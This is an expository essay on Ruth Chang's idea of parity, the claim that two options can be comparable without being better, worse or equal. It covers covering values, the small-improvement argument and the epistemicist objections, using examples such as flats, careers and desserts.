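# Parity: whether two options can be comparable yet neither better, worse nor equal

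## What does it mean to say that two options are on a par?

People ordinarily recognise three ways for two things to compare in value: the first is better, the first is worse, or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues for a fourth, in which two things are comparable even though none of these three holds, and she calls such pairs "on a par". The proposal bears on many ordinary decisions, such as choosing between careers or ways to spend a Sunday, in which a person knows a good deal about both options and still cannot call either one better.

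Someone is choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is ten minutes' walk from her office and has a single small bedroom. The other is fifty minutes away by train but is larger, with a spare room and a garden. She wants to know which would make the better home overall. The near flat is better if its short commute outweighs the other's extra space, and worse if the space outweighs the commute. If the advantages balance exactly, the flats are equally good, and anything better than one is also better than the other. After a second viewing, she may still think that none of these three verdicts is right.

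In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) calls the claim that if two items are comparable in value, then one is better, the other is better, or they are equally good, the "trichotomy thesis". Because the thesis applies only to items that are comparable, someone who thinks the two flats cannot be compared at all can accept it, and philosophers who believe in such cases usually do. The thesis rules out only a pair that is comparable yet stands in none of the three relations.

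The thesis that one comparable option must be better than, worse than or equal to another gets much of its appeal from measurement. A plank is longer than another, shorter, or the same length, and it is hard to imagine a fourth possibility. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, replies that we have no reason to expect justice, beauty or love to have the structure of length and weight. That seems right, but it only removes a reason to believe the thesis, without giving a reason to reject it.

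### A fourth relation

Chang intends parity to be a relation in its own right, not a label for whatever cases "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" leave over. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls a value relation positive if it describes how two things stand to each other, as "better than" does, and negative if it describes only how they do not stand, as "not better than" does. A set of relations is basic if its members together exhaust the ways two things can be comparable, and a single relation is basic if it belongs to such a set. On Chang's view, parity is both positive and basic. Like the other three relations, it holds only with respect to some "covering value", which for the flats is goodness as a home.

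Chang's gloss on parity is that two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She declines to call this a definition because the number of basic relations is open to debate. If there were a fifth relation besides better, worse, equal and on a par, the gloss would fit both parity and that fifth relation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the notion of a "positive" relation has no clear definition, although philosophers take it to be intuitively understandable. Chang also explains comparability through evaluative differences, that is, differences in how two things fare under the covering value. She asks whether each difference favours one side and whether its size is greater than zero. The answers distinguish the relations as follows.

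| How A and B relate | Does the difference favour one of them? | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, it favours A | More than zero |
| A is worse than B | Yes, it favours B | More than zero |
| A and B are equally good | No | Zero |
| A and B are on a par | No | More than zero |
| A and B are incomparable | There is no evaluative difference | None, not even zero |

The fourth row is the new one, and Chang illustrates it with desserts in *Hard Choices*. Lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, so the difference between them has a direction, in favour of the sorbet. The difference in tastiness between a bowl of sorbet and itself is zero. The sorbet and a slice of apple pie really do differ in tastiness, since one is tart and refreshing and the other sweet and comforting, but the difference need not favour either dessert. Chang explains this by noting that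 pleasure, like many values, has quality as well as quantity.

A defender of the trichotomy thesis will grant that the desserts differ in kind. But they will ask why that counts as a difference in how good the desserts taste, when it makes neither taste better. Neither the table nor the diamond diagram that Chang borrows from the philosopher Adam Morton resolves this question. Height on the diagram represents the usual three relations, and Chang uses width to represent parity, whereas Morton used it to represent incomparability. Because the diagram fits either view, it can make parity easier to imagine but cannot be evidence for it.

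Chang ascribes three formal features to parity. It is symmetric, so if the near flat is on a par with the large flat, the large flat is on a par with the near flat. It is irreflexive, meaning that nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. It is also not transitive, so A can be on a par with B, and B with C, without A being on a par with C.

A third flat shows why. Suppose that it is identical to the near flat except that the rent is ten pounds a month lower.

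- The near flat is on a par with the large flat.
- The large flat is on a par with the cheaper near flat, because ten pounds a month is too little to tip the comparison.
- The cheaper near flat is better than the near flat, because it costs less and is otherwise the same.

If parity were transitive, and the near flat were on a par with another flat both at its current price and at ten pounds less, then the near flat would have to be on a par with the cheaper version of itself. But the cheaper version is better, so the two are not on a par. An opponent will want to say that ten pounds is enough to make the near flat better than the other one, and Chang's "small-improvement argument" relies on judgements that such small differences are not enough.

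Transitivity does not fail in every case. A fourth flat beside the sea, with neither the short commute nor the garden, might be on a par with both the near flat and the large one. But because transitivity can fail, parity does not support an ordinary ranking. A list of homes in order of merit can put two equally good flats in joint fifth place, but not the near flat and the large one, because the cheaper near flat would have to be both above the near flat and level with the large one. The everyday use of "on a par" to mean "equal" tends to hide this difference between parity and equality.

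### Incomparable and incommensurable

Incomparability shares these formal features with parity. It is symmetric, nothing is incomparable with itself, and transitivity fails in the same way for someone who regards the large flat as incomparable with both versions of the near flat. The distinction therefore has to come from the definitions. Two items are incomparable when the covering value applies to both but no positive, basic relation holds between them. If parity is such a relation, items on a par are comparable.

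Many philosophers and economists define "incomparable" as "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", and on that definition options on a par cannot be comparable. Chang answers with a thought experiment about a "dichotomist", who recognises only two relations, better and worse. Presented with two identical bowls of ice cream, he finds that neither tastes better and declares them incomparable in tastiness. We could treat this as a harmless quirk in how he uses the word, but it is more natural to think he has overlooked that the bowls are equally good. If so, our ordinary notion of comparability is not defined by a fixed list of relations, and someone who recognises three may have overlooked a fourth.

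This shows that the trichotomy thesis needs an argument, not that it is false. Someone can show that the dichotomist is wrong by pointing to a thing and its exact duplicate, but defenders of parity have no example as uncontroversial. Still, the dispute is about more than terminology, because many philosophers, including Chang, hold that a person can be justified in choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. On that view, calling the flats incomparable implies that no one can be justified in choosing one over the other.

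"Incommensurable" is a separate term, and it is easily misunderstood. It comes from Greek mathematics, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. The diagonal is still plainly longer. By extension, two items are incommensurable in value when no single scale of units measures the value of both, but they may still be comparable. Achieving a lifelong goal does far more for a person's life than a gourmet meal, though it would be silly to say 6.4 times more. Incomparable items, however, must be incommensurable, since a shared unit would give us a means of comparing them.

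Options on a par are also incommensurable in this sense. If some unit measured how good both flats are as homes, either one flat would have more units and be better, or both would have the same number and be equally good.

Many authors, however, call two options "incommensurable" whenever neither is better and they are not equally good. On this usage, parity and incomparability are two kinds of incommensurability. Others, including the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) encouraged readers to keep the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, that is, a scale of units, but a newer text of the entry adopts the definition based on rankings. So when a philosopher claims that two careers are incommensurable, the claim may concern either units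 or rankings. The sense that concerns units fits the word's etymology better and keeps the question of measurement separate from the question of comparability.

### What cases of parity look like

Chang's stock example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is better in the respects that belong to music, and Michelangelo in those that belong to the visual arts. Their achievements differ greatly in kind, but both are creative geniuses, so Chang places them "in the same neighbourhood" of creativity overall. The two flats plausibly share these features on a smaller scale. If the large flat were instead a damp basement, still as far from the office, the two would no longer be in the same neighbourhood of overall value, and the near flat would simply be better.

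In *Hard Choices*, Chang holds that two items are on a par if they are qualitatively very different and share a neighbourhood, though she concedes that neither condition is precise. She uses "neighbourhood" in two senses. In the looser sense, it is like a grade: two essays can both earn a B even though one is better than the other, so sharing a neighbourhood does not settle which relation holds between them. In the stricter sense, two items share a neighbourhood when the difference between them has some size but favours neither. This is already her account of parity, so a sceptic who doubts that there are such differences will also doubt that there are such neighbourhoods. It therefore seems best to treat the two conditions as a guide to where parity is likely to occur, not as an independent test for it.

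Two options can be on a par without being nearly equal, even when the choice between them is important. A career in law and one in philosophy might be on a par for someone even though they would give her very different lives.

### Where the idea came from

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure as the three flats. Two poets and a novelist are candidates for a literary prize. Parfit supposes that the novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet, and that the second poet is slightly better than the first. He thought it need not follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz discussed a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Parfit and James Griffin, whose *Well-Being* also appeared in 1986, instead described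 such items as "roughly equal", which makes them comparable. Parfit later preferred to speak of imprecision.

Chang came to the subject as Parfit's student. In the acknowledgements to her Oxford thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she recalls offering a solution in his class to a problem he had posed. Her half-formed idea resembled one of his, and after a few letters she dropped her original topic. For some years she hoped that parity and Parfit's imprecise comparability were much the same notion. She changed her mind because, as she reads him, Parfit keeps the usual three relations and allows them to be imprecise.

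In 1997 she also edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, which brought together several of the main parties to the dispute. In her thesis she argued that there is no incomparability among things that bear value. In the 2002 article she argues more cautiously that parity is possible and probably common, and she leaves room for incomparability where the relevant considerations cannot be weighed against one another.

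### What a defender has to show

The argument of the article is an argument by elimination, and Chang divides it into three claims:

1. Some pairs of options fall outside the usual three relations: neither is better, and they are not equally good.
2. At least some of those pairs are comparable.
3. These are not cases of vagueness, in which "better than" has no definite application, much as "bald" has none to a man with thinning hair.

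Each claim has its own opponents. Some philosophers reject the first because they think one of the usual three relations always holds and that in hard cases we don't know which. Raz could accept the first and reject the second. The third is necessary because Chang's arguments for the other two proceed by small changes, such as a dollar's difference in salary or a slightly less gifted sculptor, and such reasoning is notorious for relying on vague words.

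If all three claims are true, the trichotomy thesis is false. But Chang regards the elimination as only half of the case for parity. The other half is to explain what the fourth relation is and how it is useful in philosophy.

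## Why does a comparison need a covering value?

In her thesis, Chang concludes that "better than" always has three places to fill: x is better than y with respect to V, where V is the covering value. For example, philosophy is better than push-pin, an old children's game, as a way of understanding the world, but worse as a way to relax. If someone says only that philosophy is better, we do not yet know what she means. Chang makes the same point about comparisons that don't involve value, since one rod can be greater than another in length or mass but cannot just be greater. Words like "kinder" look like exceptions only because they already name the respect in which things are being compared.

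Chang uses "value" very broadly here. Beauty and well-being can be covering values, but so can cruelty, efficiency and pleasingness to one's grandmother.

Some philosophers may think they can do without covering values. Someone who believes that happiness is the only ultimate value might see no need to name a respect because it is always happiness, but happiness is still a respect. Someone else might hold that one thing is better than another if people prefer it, and that people can simply prefer things. Chang answers with a person who prefers skiing to hiking because it is more pleasant, hiking to a trip to the Bahamas because it is cheaper, and the Bahamas to skiing because they are more exotic. Her preferences seem circular, but they are consistent because the respect changes at each step.

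The skier could reply that she also has an overall preference, which takes pleasure, cost and novelty together. People often say that one option is better "all things considered", and the phrase does not sound like it names a respect. Chang agrees that it is not a value, and treats it as a placeholder for one. We cannot say whether efficiency contributes more than kindness to being better "all things considered" until we know what the phrase stands for. Efficiency contributes more if it stands for economic well-being, but kindness does if it stands for moral goodness.

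### What goes into a covering value

Most covering values have several parts, which Chang calls contributory values. Originality, insight, clarity and a sense of history all contribute to philosophical talent. Philosophical talent in turn contributes to how good someone would be as the new holder of a philosophy chair, as do administrative skill and the ability to attract good graduate students.

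A list of contributory values does not identify a covering value, because the covering value also depends on how much each of them counts. Originality contributes more to philosophical talent than historical knowledge does. If you ask how talented a philosopher is and I praise only her knowledge of history, you will reasonably want to know how original she is. If historical knowledge counted for more than originality, we would be talking about a different value. We also can't expect a formula that gives each part a fixed weight, since Chang allows that beyond a certain point more of a good quality can make things worse.

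In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, Chang describes two candidates for a philosophy job. One is a first-rate philosopher but a mediocre teacher, and the other is a first-rate teacher but a passable philosopher. Suppose that only philosophical talent and teaching ability matter.

- At a leading research university, the covering value is goodness as a member of a research department. Philosophical talent contributes more to this than teaching ability, so the first candidate is better.
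- At a college that exists mainly to teach, the covering value is goodness as a member of a teaching department. Teaching ability contributes more, so the second candidate is better.

The candidates haven't changed, and both committees consider the same two contributory values. But the question of which candidate is better has no answer until we know what the job is. Parity depends on the job too. At a third university, which cares a great deal about both research and teaching, the two candidates might be on a par.

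The covering value also determines which considerations are irrelevant. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) contrasts a fashion designer choosing between two models with a committee choosing between two philosophers. Beauty matters to the designer's choice but doesn't decide it, because the models are equally beautiful, whereas it should not matter to the committee's choice at all.

### Comparing a number with a meal

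Two things are noncomparable with respect to a covering value if the value fails to apply to even one of them. A bowl of soup and the number four are noncomparable in tastiness, because a number can't have any taste, even a bland or disgusting one. According to Chang, a lamp could be tasty but isn't, so the soup is tastier than the lamp. A different covering value may apply to both a number and a food. Chang suggests, for example, that the number nine might be more pleasant to think about than rotten eggs.

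Two things can be incomparable only with respect to a covering value that applies to both. Tastiness does not apply to numbers, so the noncomparability of a number and a meal in taste is no evidence that two things that do have a taste could be incomparable. Noncomparability also makes little difference to practical decisions, because nobody has to choose between a number and a meal on the basis of taste.

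People who say that you can't compare apples and oranges, or chalk and cheese, have often just left out the covering value. Cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming present, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we cannot compare the genius of a scientist with the honour of a gentleman. Chang points out that this could mean that no covering value includes what is good in itself about both, which is not a claim of incomparability, or that there is such a value and the two are incomparable under it.

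It is fair to ask people who believe in incomparability to name a covering value, but Chang has to name one too. If no value covers both the scientist's genius and the gentleman's honour, they are not on a par either. Parity is most plausible between things that are good in very different ways, and a covering value is hardest to name in those cases.

### From easy cases to nameless values

Chang's response is to start from easy cases. She calls a very good instance of a value "notable" and a very poor one "nominal", and the nominal-notable argument takes its name from these. Happiness and the pleasure of eating may seem too different to compare. But the happiness of achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal plainly contributes more to a person's life than the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. The argument goes as follows:

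1. A notable instance of one value is better than a nominal instance of another, very different value.
2. One thing can be better than another only with respect to a covering value that applies to both.
3. So there is a covering value that applies to both.

In this example, the covering value is well-being, but covering values often have no name. Someone reading a menu may find that the grilled cheese sandwich is cheapest, the broccoli healthiest and the steak tastiest, and decide that the broccoli is best all things considered. Chang believes there is a more comprehensive value here that has cost, health and taste as parts, although English has no word for it.

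Chang applies the same reasoning to conflicts between morality and self-interest. You are leading a marathon, with a mile to go, when you see a stranger drowning in a pond. He will die unless you stop, but stopping will lose you the race. You do not care about morality and nobody would ever find out, so running on would do you very little harm. You still ought to stop. Chang coins the word "prumorality" for whatever matters in such a conflict, and argues that it stands for a nameless value with both moral parts and prudential ones, which concern one's own good.

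Chang also argues that a hard choice is no sign that a covering value is missing. A very original philosopher who knows little history is clearly more talented than an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. If the second philosopher is instead a superb historian with some originality, it is hard to say who is more talented, but philosophical talent is still the covering value.

But this argument moves too quickly from easy cases to hard ones. Chang claims only that each conflict between morality and self-interest that we can rationally resolve has some covering value, not that the same value covers them all. The drowning stranger example therefore shows at most that there is a covering value for cases in which the same thing matters as in that one. Someone who finds it hard to choose between a charity and her pension needs a further reason to think that hers is one of those cases. The chaining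 argument for comparability, which also moves from easy cases to hard ones, avoids this problem by keeping the covering value fixed.

### Does a clear verdict need a covering value?

The second step of the argument is the most open to doubt. Perhaps the runner simply has a stronger reason to save the stranger than to win, and no further value is needed to explain why. Chang compares this view to physics, where gravity and electromagnetism interact as they do because of what each of them is, and no third force contains them both.

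Chang objects that philosophical talent clearly explains why one candidate's originality counts for more than another's sense of history, so defenders of this view need to say why some conflicts have a covering value and others don't. She also argues that the weight of a reason depends on circumstances. The low price of the sandwich matters more to someone with twenty dollars than to someone with fifty. If nothing further explains this, there are an enormous number of unexplained facts about how much each consideration counts.

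Chang's main argument is that the same values can have different weights even when the circumstances of the choice are the same. Suppose that only you can save a child in Bangkok. Normally, the more you would have to sacrifice, the less your duty to save the child weighs against that sacrifice. Now suppose that nobody in history has ever done more than duty requires, and that a meteor is about to destroy the earth. What matters might then be that someone does so just once, and if so, a greater sacrifice would count in favour of the rescue. Chang concludes that something beyond the duty and the sacrifice must fix their weights. But an opponent can reply that she has added a third value, going beyond duty, so it is no surprise if the verdict changes.

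Chang argues that purposes and principles cannot replace a covering value. If a committee's purpose is to hire the best philosopher, that purpose already refers to goodness as a philosopher, which is a covering value. A principle that only lists how much each consideration counts cannot replace one either, because two people who accepted the same list could not disagree about the weights, yet people who agree about what matters often do.

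This rules out weights that we simply make up, but not the view that there are basic facts about which reasons are stronger, because people can disagree about those facts and be wrong. Chang says that explanation ends too soon on this view, but her own goes only a little further. On why the parts of a value fit together as they do, she compares a value to a jigsaw whose picture shows where each piece goes, and calls the underlying question a "profound mystery". So a clear verdict is good evidence that there is something to be right about, but much weaker evidence that it is a single value.

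### Are nameless values only labels?

Values can lack names, but on Chang's view not every collection of considerations amounts to a value. She calls the invented ones "Frankenstein" values and offers a way to detect them. Suppose you had to choose the best of a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, judging the corkscrew by its usefulness, the equation by its beauty and the sushi by its taste. You would not know where to begin. If you announced that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, nobody could say you were wrong. But a beauty pageant judge who gave 90 per cent of the marks for poise in a swimsuit might be making a mistake. If so, the official criteria are an attempt to capture a real value, here a dated ideal of femininity.

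The lack of a name for a covering value is certainly not a good objection to its existence. Aristotle thought that several virtues had no name, and Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950 comparing how badly their bosses behave. They can agree that demanding sex in exchange for keeping a job is worse than making jokes of predatory behaviour, although the term "sexual harassment" does not yet exist. They might have doubted that a single wrong connected their complaints if someone had told them so, but they would have been mistaken.

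This is a good example of a concept that people used before they had a word for it. But it persuades us partly because we now have the concept and can see what its instances have in common. We cannot yet see what cost, health and taste have in common, or what winning a race and saving a stranger do. The pageant test shows only that a judgement can be mistaken, which someone who believes in basic facts about reasons would also accept.

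The 2004 papers are also in tension with Chang's thesis, which held that comparisons between the things that have a value help to make that value what it is. Philosophical talent, for instance, would be a different value if a little quirky talent counted as more of it than a great deal of sublime talent. If so, it is hard to see how the value could also explain the results of those comparisons. The 2004 papers rely on the value to explain them, since otherwise "prumorality" would be little more than a name for the list of correct verdicts.

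A defender of parity does not need to settle this. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang allows the covering consideration to be several values at once, even if only the word "and" joins them. Two options can then be on a par with respect to cost, health and taste together, whether or not these form a single value. Parity still requires facts about how the options compare when we take all three into account.

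### Is there a standpoint that covers morality and self-interest?

Some philosophers deny that there are such facts where morality conflicts with self-interest. Henry Sidgwick could not reconcile the two, and spoke of a duality of practical reason. Chang cites David Copp's 1997 article on the ring of Gyges for the view that moral and prudential values are distinct and that neither reduces to the other. She describes such values as contributing to no common value. On this view, the runner ought morally to stop and perhaps ought prudentially to run on, but there is nothing she ought to do overall. The two options would be noncomparable in this respect, and so could not be on a par.

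Chang replies that we do make such judgements and that some are obvious. For example, it is better to save a drowning baby than to keep an expensive pair of Italian shoes dry. Sidgwick, she says, reported that he could not see how to combine the two kinds of value, but did not argue that it was impossible. Chang adds that if the easy cases are an illusion, her opponents should explain why they seem so much like the easy cases about philosophers.

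They could explain this by saying that when we say you ought to save the baby, we may be speaking from the moral point of view, which most of us take up without noticing. A clear case in which self-interest outweighs a moral requirement would be a better test, but such cases are hard to find. If you break a promise to meet a friend for coffee because you would otherwise lose a leg, almost everyone will say that you did the right thing, but most will also say that morality allowed it. So the easy cases favour Chang, because she takes what people say at face value, but they are not decisive.

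Chang's own account also leaves a version of the problem in place. She thinks we face two questions: what should matter in this situation, and which option is better given what matters. The runner who thinks only winning matters has made a mistake about the first. If a further covering value makes this a mistake, we can ask why that value should matter, and so on. If no covering value does, then some questions about what to do have correct answers without one. Chang sets aside the question of how we settle which situation we are in, and anyone who agrees with Copp will say that this is where morality and self-interest really conflict.

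### Can a choice be justified without a comparison?

Whether a justified choice requires a comparison is a separate question from what makes one option better than another. Chang thinks it does, and calls this view comparativism. The view is appealing because it connects values with reasons in a simple way. If one option is better, you have most reason to choose it, and if two are equally good, you have sufficient reason to choose either. If they are incomparable, she argues, your reasons cannot guide your choice, and choosing one of them falls outside practical reason.

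Raz disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that reasons usually make several options eligible, meaning that choosing any one of them would not be unjustified, and that the will then settles which one we take. So in his example, someone who could become a clarinettist or a lawyer is justified in choosing either career even if the two are incomparable. On this view, an option only has to be no worse than the alternatives, and neither of two incomparable options is worse than the other.

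Chang replies that this conflates two ways of being no worse. An option may have been compared with the others and found no worse, or it may not have been compared at all. She suspects that the second seems good enough only because we are thinking of limited systems of rules. The law does not regulate how often you brush your teeth, so brushing them twice a day is legally justified by default. But practical reason applies to everything we do intentionally, so nothing can be justified by default in this way.

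This may explain why some people find Raz's view attractive, but it doesn't show that the view is false. The would-be clarinettist can point to the music, the skill and the company of other players rather than rely on a default. These are reasons for the career whether or not it can be compared with a career in law. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues that even comparativists have no reason to reject the rule that an option need only be no worse than the others.

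Other philosophers argue that a choice can be justified without comparing the options. Michael Stocker argues that an option can be justified because it is excellent of its kind and good enough for a good life, even if something better is available. Chang answers that being good enough still depends on the options being comparable. This doesn't seem to follow, since a holiday can meet a person's standard for a good holiday whatever the alternatives are like. Anderson discusses someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, and says that she should think about what she owes to each of them, not about which is worth more. Chang has a better answer here, because if both obligations apply and the daughter cannot meet both, she will have to ask which is more important.

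## Why deny that such options are equally good?

The small-improvement argument is the standard reason for denying that two options must be equally good if neither is better. Its best-known example is Raz's choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The person choosing has thought carefully about both, and neither seems better to her. If the legal career paid a thousand dollars more, it would be slightly better than before, but it still wouldn't seem better than the musical one. If the two had been equally good, even a slight improvement would have made the legal career the better one.

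With goodness as a career as the covering value, the argument runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with the extra thousand dollars is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra thousand dollars is not better than the musical career.
4. If two things are equally good, whatever is better than one of them is better than the other.
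5. So the legal and musical careers are not equally good.
6. So the legal career is neither better than, worse than nor equal to the musical career.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang derives step 4 from the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison under the same covering value. She calls this the "Substitutability of Equality".

The idea is older than the debate about parity. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used a similar pattern to tell indifference from preference. Ronald de Sousa gave a version about preferences in 1974. In the 1980s Raz applied it to judgements of value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicting moral requirements.

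The covering value has to stay the same throughout the argument. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected to Chang that the extra money makes the job better only as a legal career, not as a career. She replies that the argument also works when the options are compared as legal careers, because a job in public interest law with an extra thousand dollars need not be a better legal career than a job in corporate law. There also seems little reason to grant the objection, since pay plainly contributes to how good a career is.

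### Is the principle about equality safe?

In *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, Thomas Raleigh shows that the argument can run in reverse. If we assume that one of the usual three relations always holds, the ordinary legal career and the musical career are equally good, since neither is better. The better-paid legal career is also neither better nor worse than the musical one, so those two are equally good as well. But the better-paid legal career is better than the ordinary one. The two legal careers are therefore each exactly as good as the musical one without being as good as each other, so equal goodness is not transitive. Raleigh concludes that neither version of the argument makes progress unless we already have a reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

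There does seem to be such a reason in the case of value. If two careers are exactly as good as each other, it is hard to see how a third could be better than one without being better than the other. A relation that allowed this would be much closer to Parfit's rough equality than to equality.

In 2010, Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection to the version of the argument about preferences, which concludes that a person can rationally lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. They claim that the reasons for its two main premises conflict, so we should not accept both. Similarly, if one witness says a man was in Leeds at noon and another says he was in York, we have some reason to believe each witness but no reason to believe both. Erik Carlson replies in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the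 premises removes the conflict.

If Carlson is right, the objection only shows that the argument needs careful wording. The objection also seems weaker against the version about careers. Our lawyer-clarinettist would have said that neither career is better, for the same reasons, even if she had heard about the higher salary first.

Even if every step is true, the argument does not establish parity, and Raz himself takes the careers to be incomparable. Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by the vagueness of words like "better". At most, the argument shows that the options are not equally good, and only if we can trust the judgements in steps 1 and 3.

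### The reply from ignorance

Perhaps we can't deny that the careers are equally good. According to epistemicism, either one is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which. Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz in 1989, and Chang thought in 2002 that no believer in incomparability had answered it adequately. More recent defences of epistemicism include Forrester's *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (2022) and Schulz's *Parity versus Ignorance* (2023).

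An epistemicist has to say something about the better-paid legal career, and what is true of it depends on the facts we are ignorant of:

- If the original legal career is better than the musical one, or equally good, then the better-paid one is better too, and step 3 is false.
- If the musical career is better, step 1 is false. The extra thousand dollars may or may not be enough to close the gap.

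Either way, one of the steps is false, but the person choosing cannot tell which. This ignorance also explains why small improvements seem to make no difference. If two jars of different shapes are full of lentils, you may be unable to tell by looking which holds more, and adding one lentil to the first won't help. Nobody would conclude that the quantities stand in a fourth relation besides more, less and equal. So a hard choice that stays hard after a small improvement is no evidence against epistemicism. The argument needs the judgement that neither career is better, which is stronger than the judgement that one can't see which is better.

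Forrester argues that epistemicism also leaves less to explain. If we rank versions of the legal career by salary, an epistemicist needs only one point where they go from worse than the musical career to better. A defender of parity needs two, one where they stop being worse and another where they start being better, and has to explain why there is a region between them. This is a real advantage, but it requires an exact salary at which the legal career becomes better, and nothing we know about careers suggests what would determine that salary.

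Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *Consequences of comparability*, reach a similar position by a different argument. They defend comparability as a principle of the logic of comparatives and, with some further premises, conclude that there is almost always some unique thing we ought to do. On this view, we can know that step 1 or step 3 is false without knowing anything about law or music. But people who find both steps compelling will think they provide counterexamples to the principle.

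Epistemicism also implies that one career is almost certainly better, since two such different careers are very unlikely to be exactly equal. This is uncomfortable in practice because, whichever she chooses, she may be making a mistake that no amount of reflection would reveal.

### Coffee and jasmine tea

Chang answers with a case that seems to rule out ignorance. You taste a cup of sharp, full-bodied coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. According to Chang, you know everything relevant to the comparison, and you have first-person authority over it, which means that your own judgement settles which drink tastes better to you. A sceptic would have to say that one of them does taste better to you, or that they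 taste equally good, and that you could never find out.

Jeff McMahan pointed out to Chang that, because you cannot taste both drinks at once, your memory of the coffee may be fading by the time you drink the tea. He had experienced this with whiskeys. She therefore offers a second example, in which you look at a blue dress and a red dress side by side and ask which you like better.

Another worry is that our judgements of taste have a margin of error. Chang accepts that we might not notice an added grain of sugar. In *Hard Choices*, where she compares lemon sorbet with apple pie, she responds by making the improvement bigger. If you can't be sure that one dollop of whipped cream makes the pie tastier, you can add two and an extra pinch of cinnamon. The pie is now definitely tastier than it was, but you may still judge that it is no better than the sorbet.

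Schulz resists the appeal to first-person authority with an anti-luminosity argument of the kind Timothy Williamson made famous. A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, we are in a position to know that it does. Williamson argued that even feeling cold is not luminous. As a cold morning slowly warms up, there is a last moment at which you feel cold, and you cannot reliably tell it apart from the next moment, at which you don't. If you believed at that last moment that you felt cold, you would be right partly by luck, so your belief would not be knowledge. If we can fail to know that we feel cold, we can presumably fail to know which drink tastes better to us.

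This shows that first-person authority has limits, but it works best for differences we can barely detect, and the whipped cream is easy to detect. To explain why the cream doesn't settle the matter, an epistemicist has to say that we are bad at weighing different kinds of pleasure against each other, as well as at telling similar tastes apart. Schulz does appeal to limits on our ability to reflect as well as to discriminate. But it is then unclear what we are getting wrong. If somebody has savoured both desserts and finds neither tastier, a hidden fact that the pie tastes better to her seems rather mysterious.

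If she reliably reached for the pie whenever she was distracted, we might tell her that she had liked it better all along. But without such evidence, her own judgement is probably the best guide we have. One genuine case is enough to show that an option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another.

### From drinks to careers

It is much less clear whether the argument from drinks applies to careers. Chang finds it natural to suppose that comparisons have the same structure in all hard cases, but she accepts that a sceptic could distinguish these cases on principled grounds. The coffee example works because the drinker's judgement settles how the drinks compare. Our judgement doesn't settle which career is better, which is why people can look back and say they chose the wrong one. It has even less authority over public policy, where a minister comparing two ways of distributing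 a benefit can be wrong both about what each would do and about which is more just.

*Hard Choices* offers an example of an important comparison that is also a matter of first-person authority. A patient must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and judges that neither is less painful overall. But she has authority only over how much something hurts when she feels it. She hasn't yet had either pain, so she could easily be wrong about what a year of headaches would be like.

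For cases without first-person authority, Chang describes a committee that has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. The members have read everything, argued at length and consulted experts around the world, and they conclude that neither has shown more. Chang says that their thorough investigation has given them positive evidence that neither is better, so they are not simply uncertain. Such judgements are common, and an epistemicist must treat them all as mistakes or as lucky guesses that the two are equal. Chang thinks that the epistemicist should explain why we go wrong so regularly.

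One explanation is that we confuse "we can't find that either is better" with "neither is better". Chang replies that the committee members have evidence that neither philosopher is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. They certainly have evidence that neither is far ahead. But if comparing such different work is as difficult as everyone agrees, it is hard to say what could show that neither is even slightly ahead. The committee example is some evidence against epistemicism, but weaker evidence than the coffee example.

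In *Hard Choices*, Chang adds that decisions require "practical certainty" rather than knowledge. Practical certainty depends on how confident we are and on what is at stake. Being fairly sure that you turned off the kitchen lights is enough to keep going to work, but being fairly sure that you didn't leave your baby in a hot car is not. Chang thinks we can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. This may be enough for deciding what to do, but we could still be wrong. Practical certainty is also hardest to achieve when the stakes are high, as they are with careers.

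### One dollar at a time

Chang also gives an abstract version of the argument, which does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It starts from the claim that, for at least some very different careers, a single dollar of salary cannot change one from worse than the other to better. She thinks we can accept this without knowing the details of the careers. We can then imagine a series of legal careers that differ only in salary, from one so badly paid that it is worse than the musical career to one so well paid that it is better.

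1. Since no single dollar takes the legal career from worse to better, some version in between is neither worse nor better than the musical career.
2. Suppose that this version and the musical career are equally good.
3. Then with fifty cents more it would be better than the musical career, and with fifty cents less it would be worse.
4. But those two salaries are only a dollar apart, so a dollar would make the difference between worse and better after all.
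5. So the version in between is not equally good either.

The reasoning is valid and rests on few assumptions. An epistemicist will reject the general claim and say that some dollar makes the difference, although nobody could identify which one. That is hard to believe, but so are many consequences of reasoning in small steps. Chang needs a separate argument to show that vagueness is not responsible.

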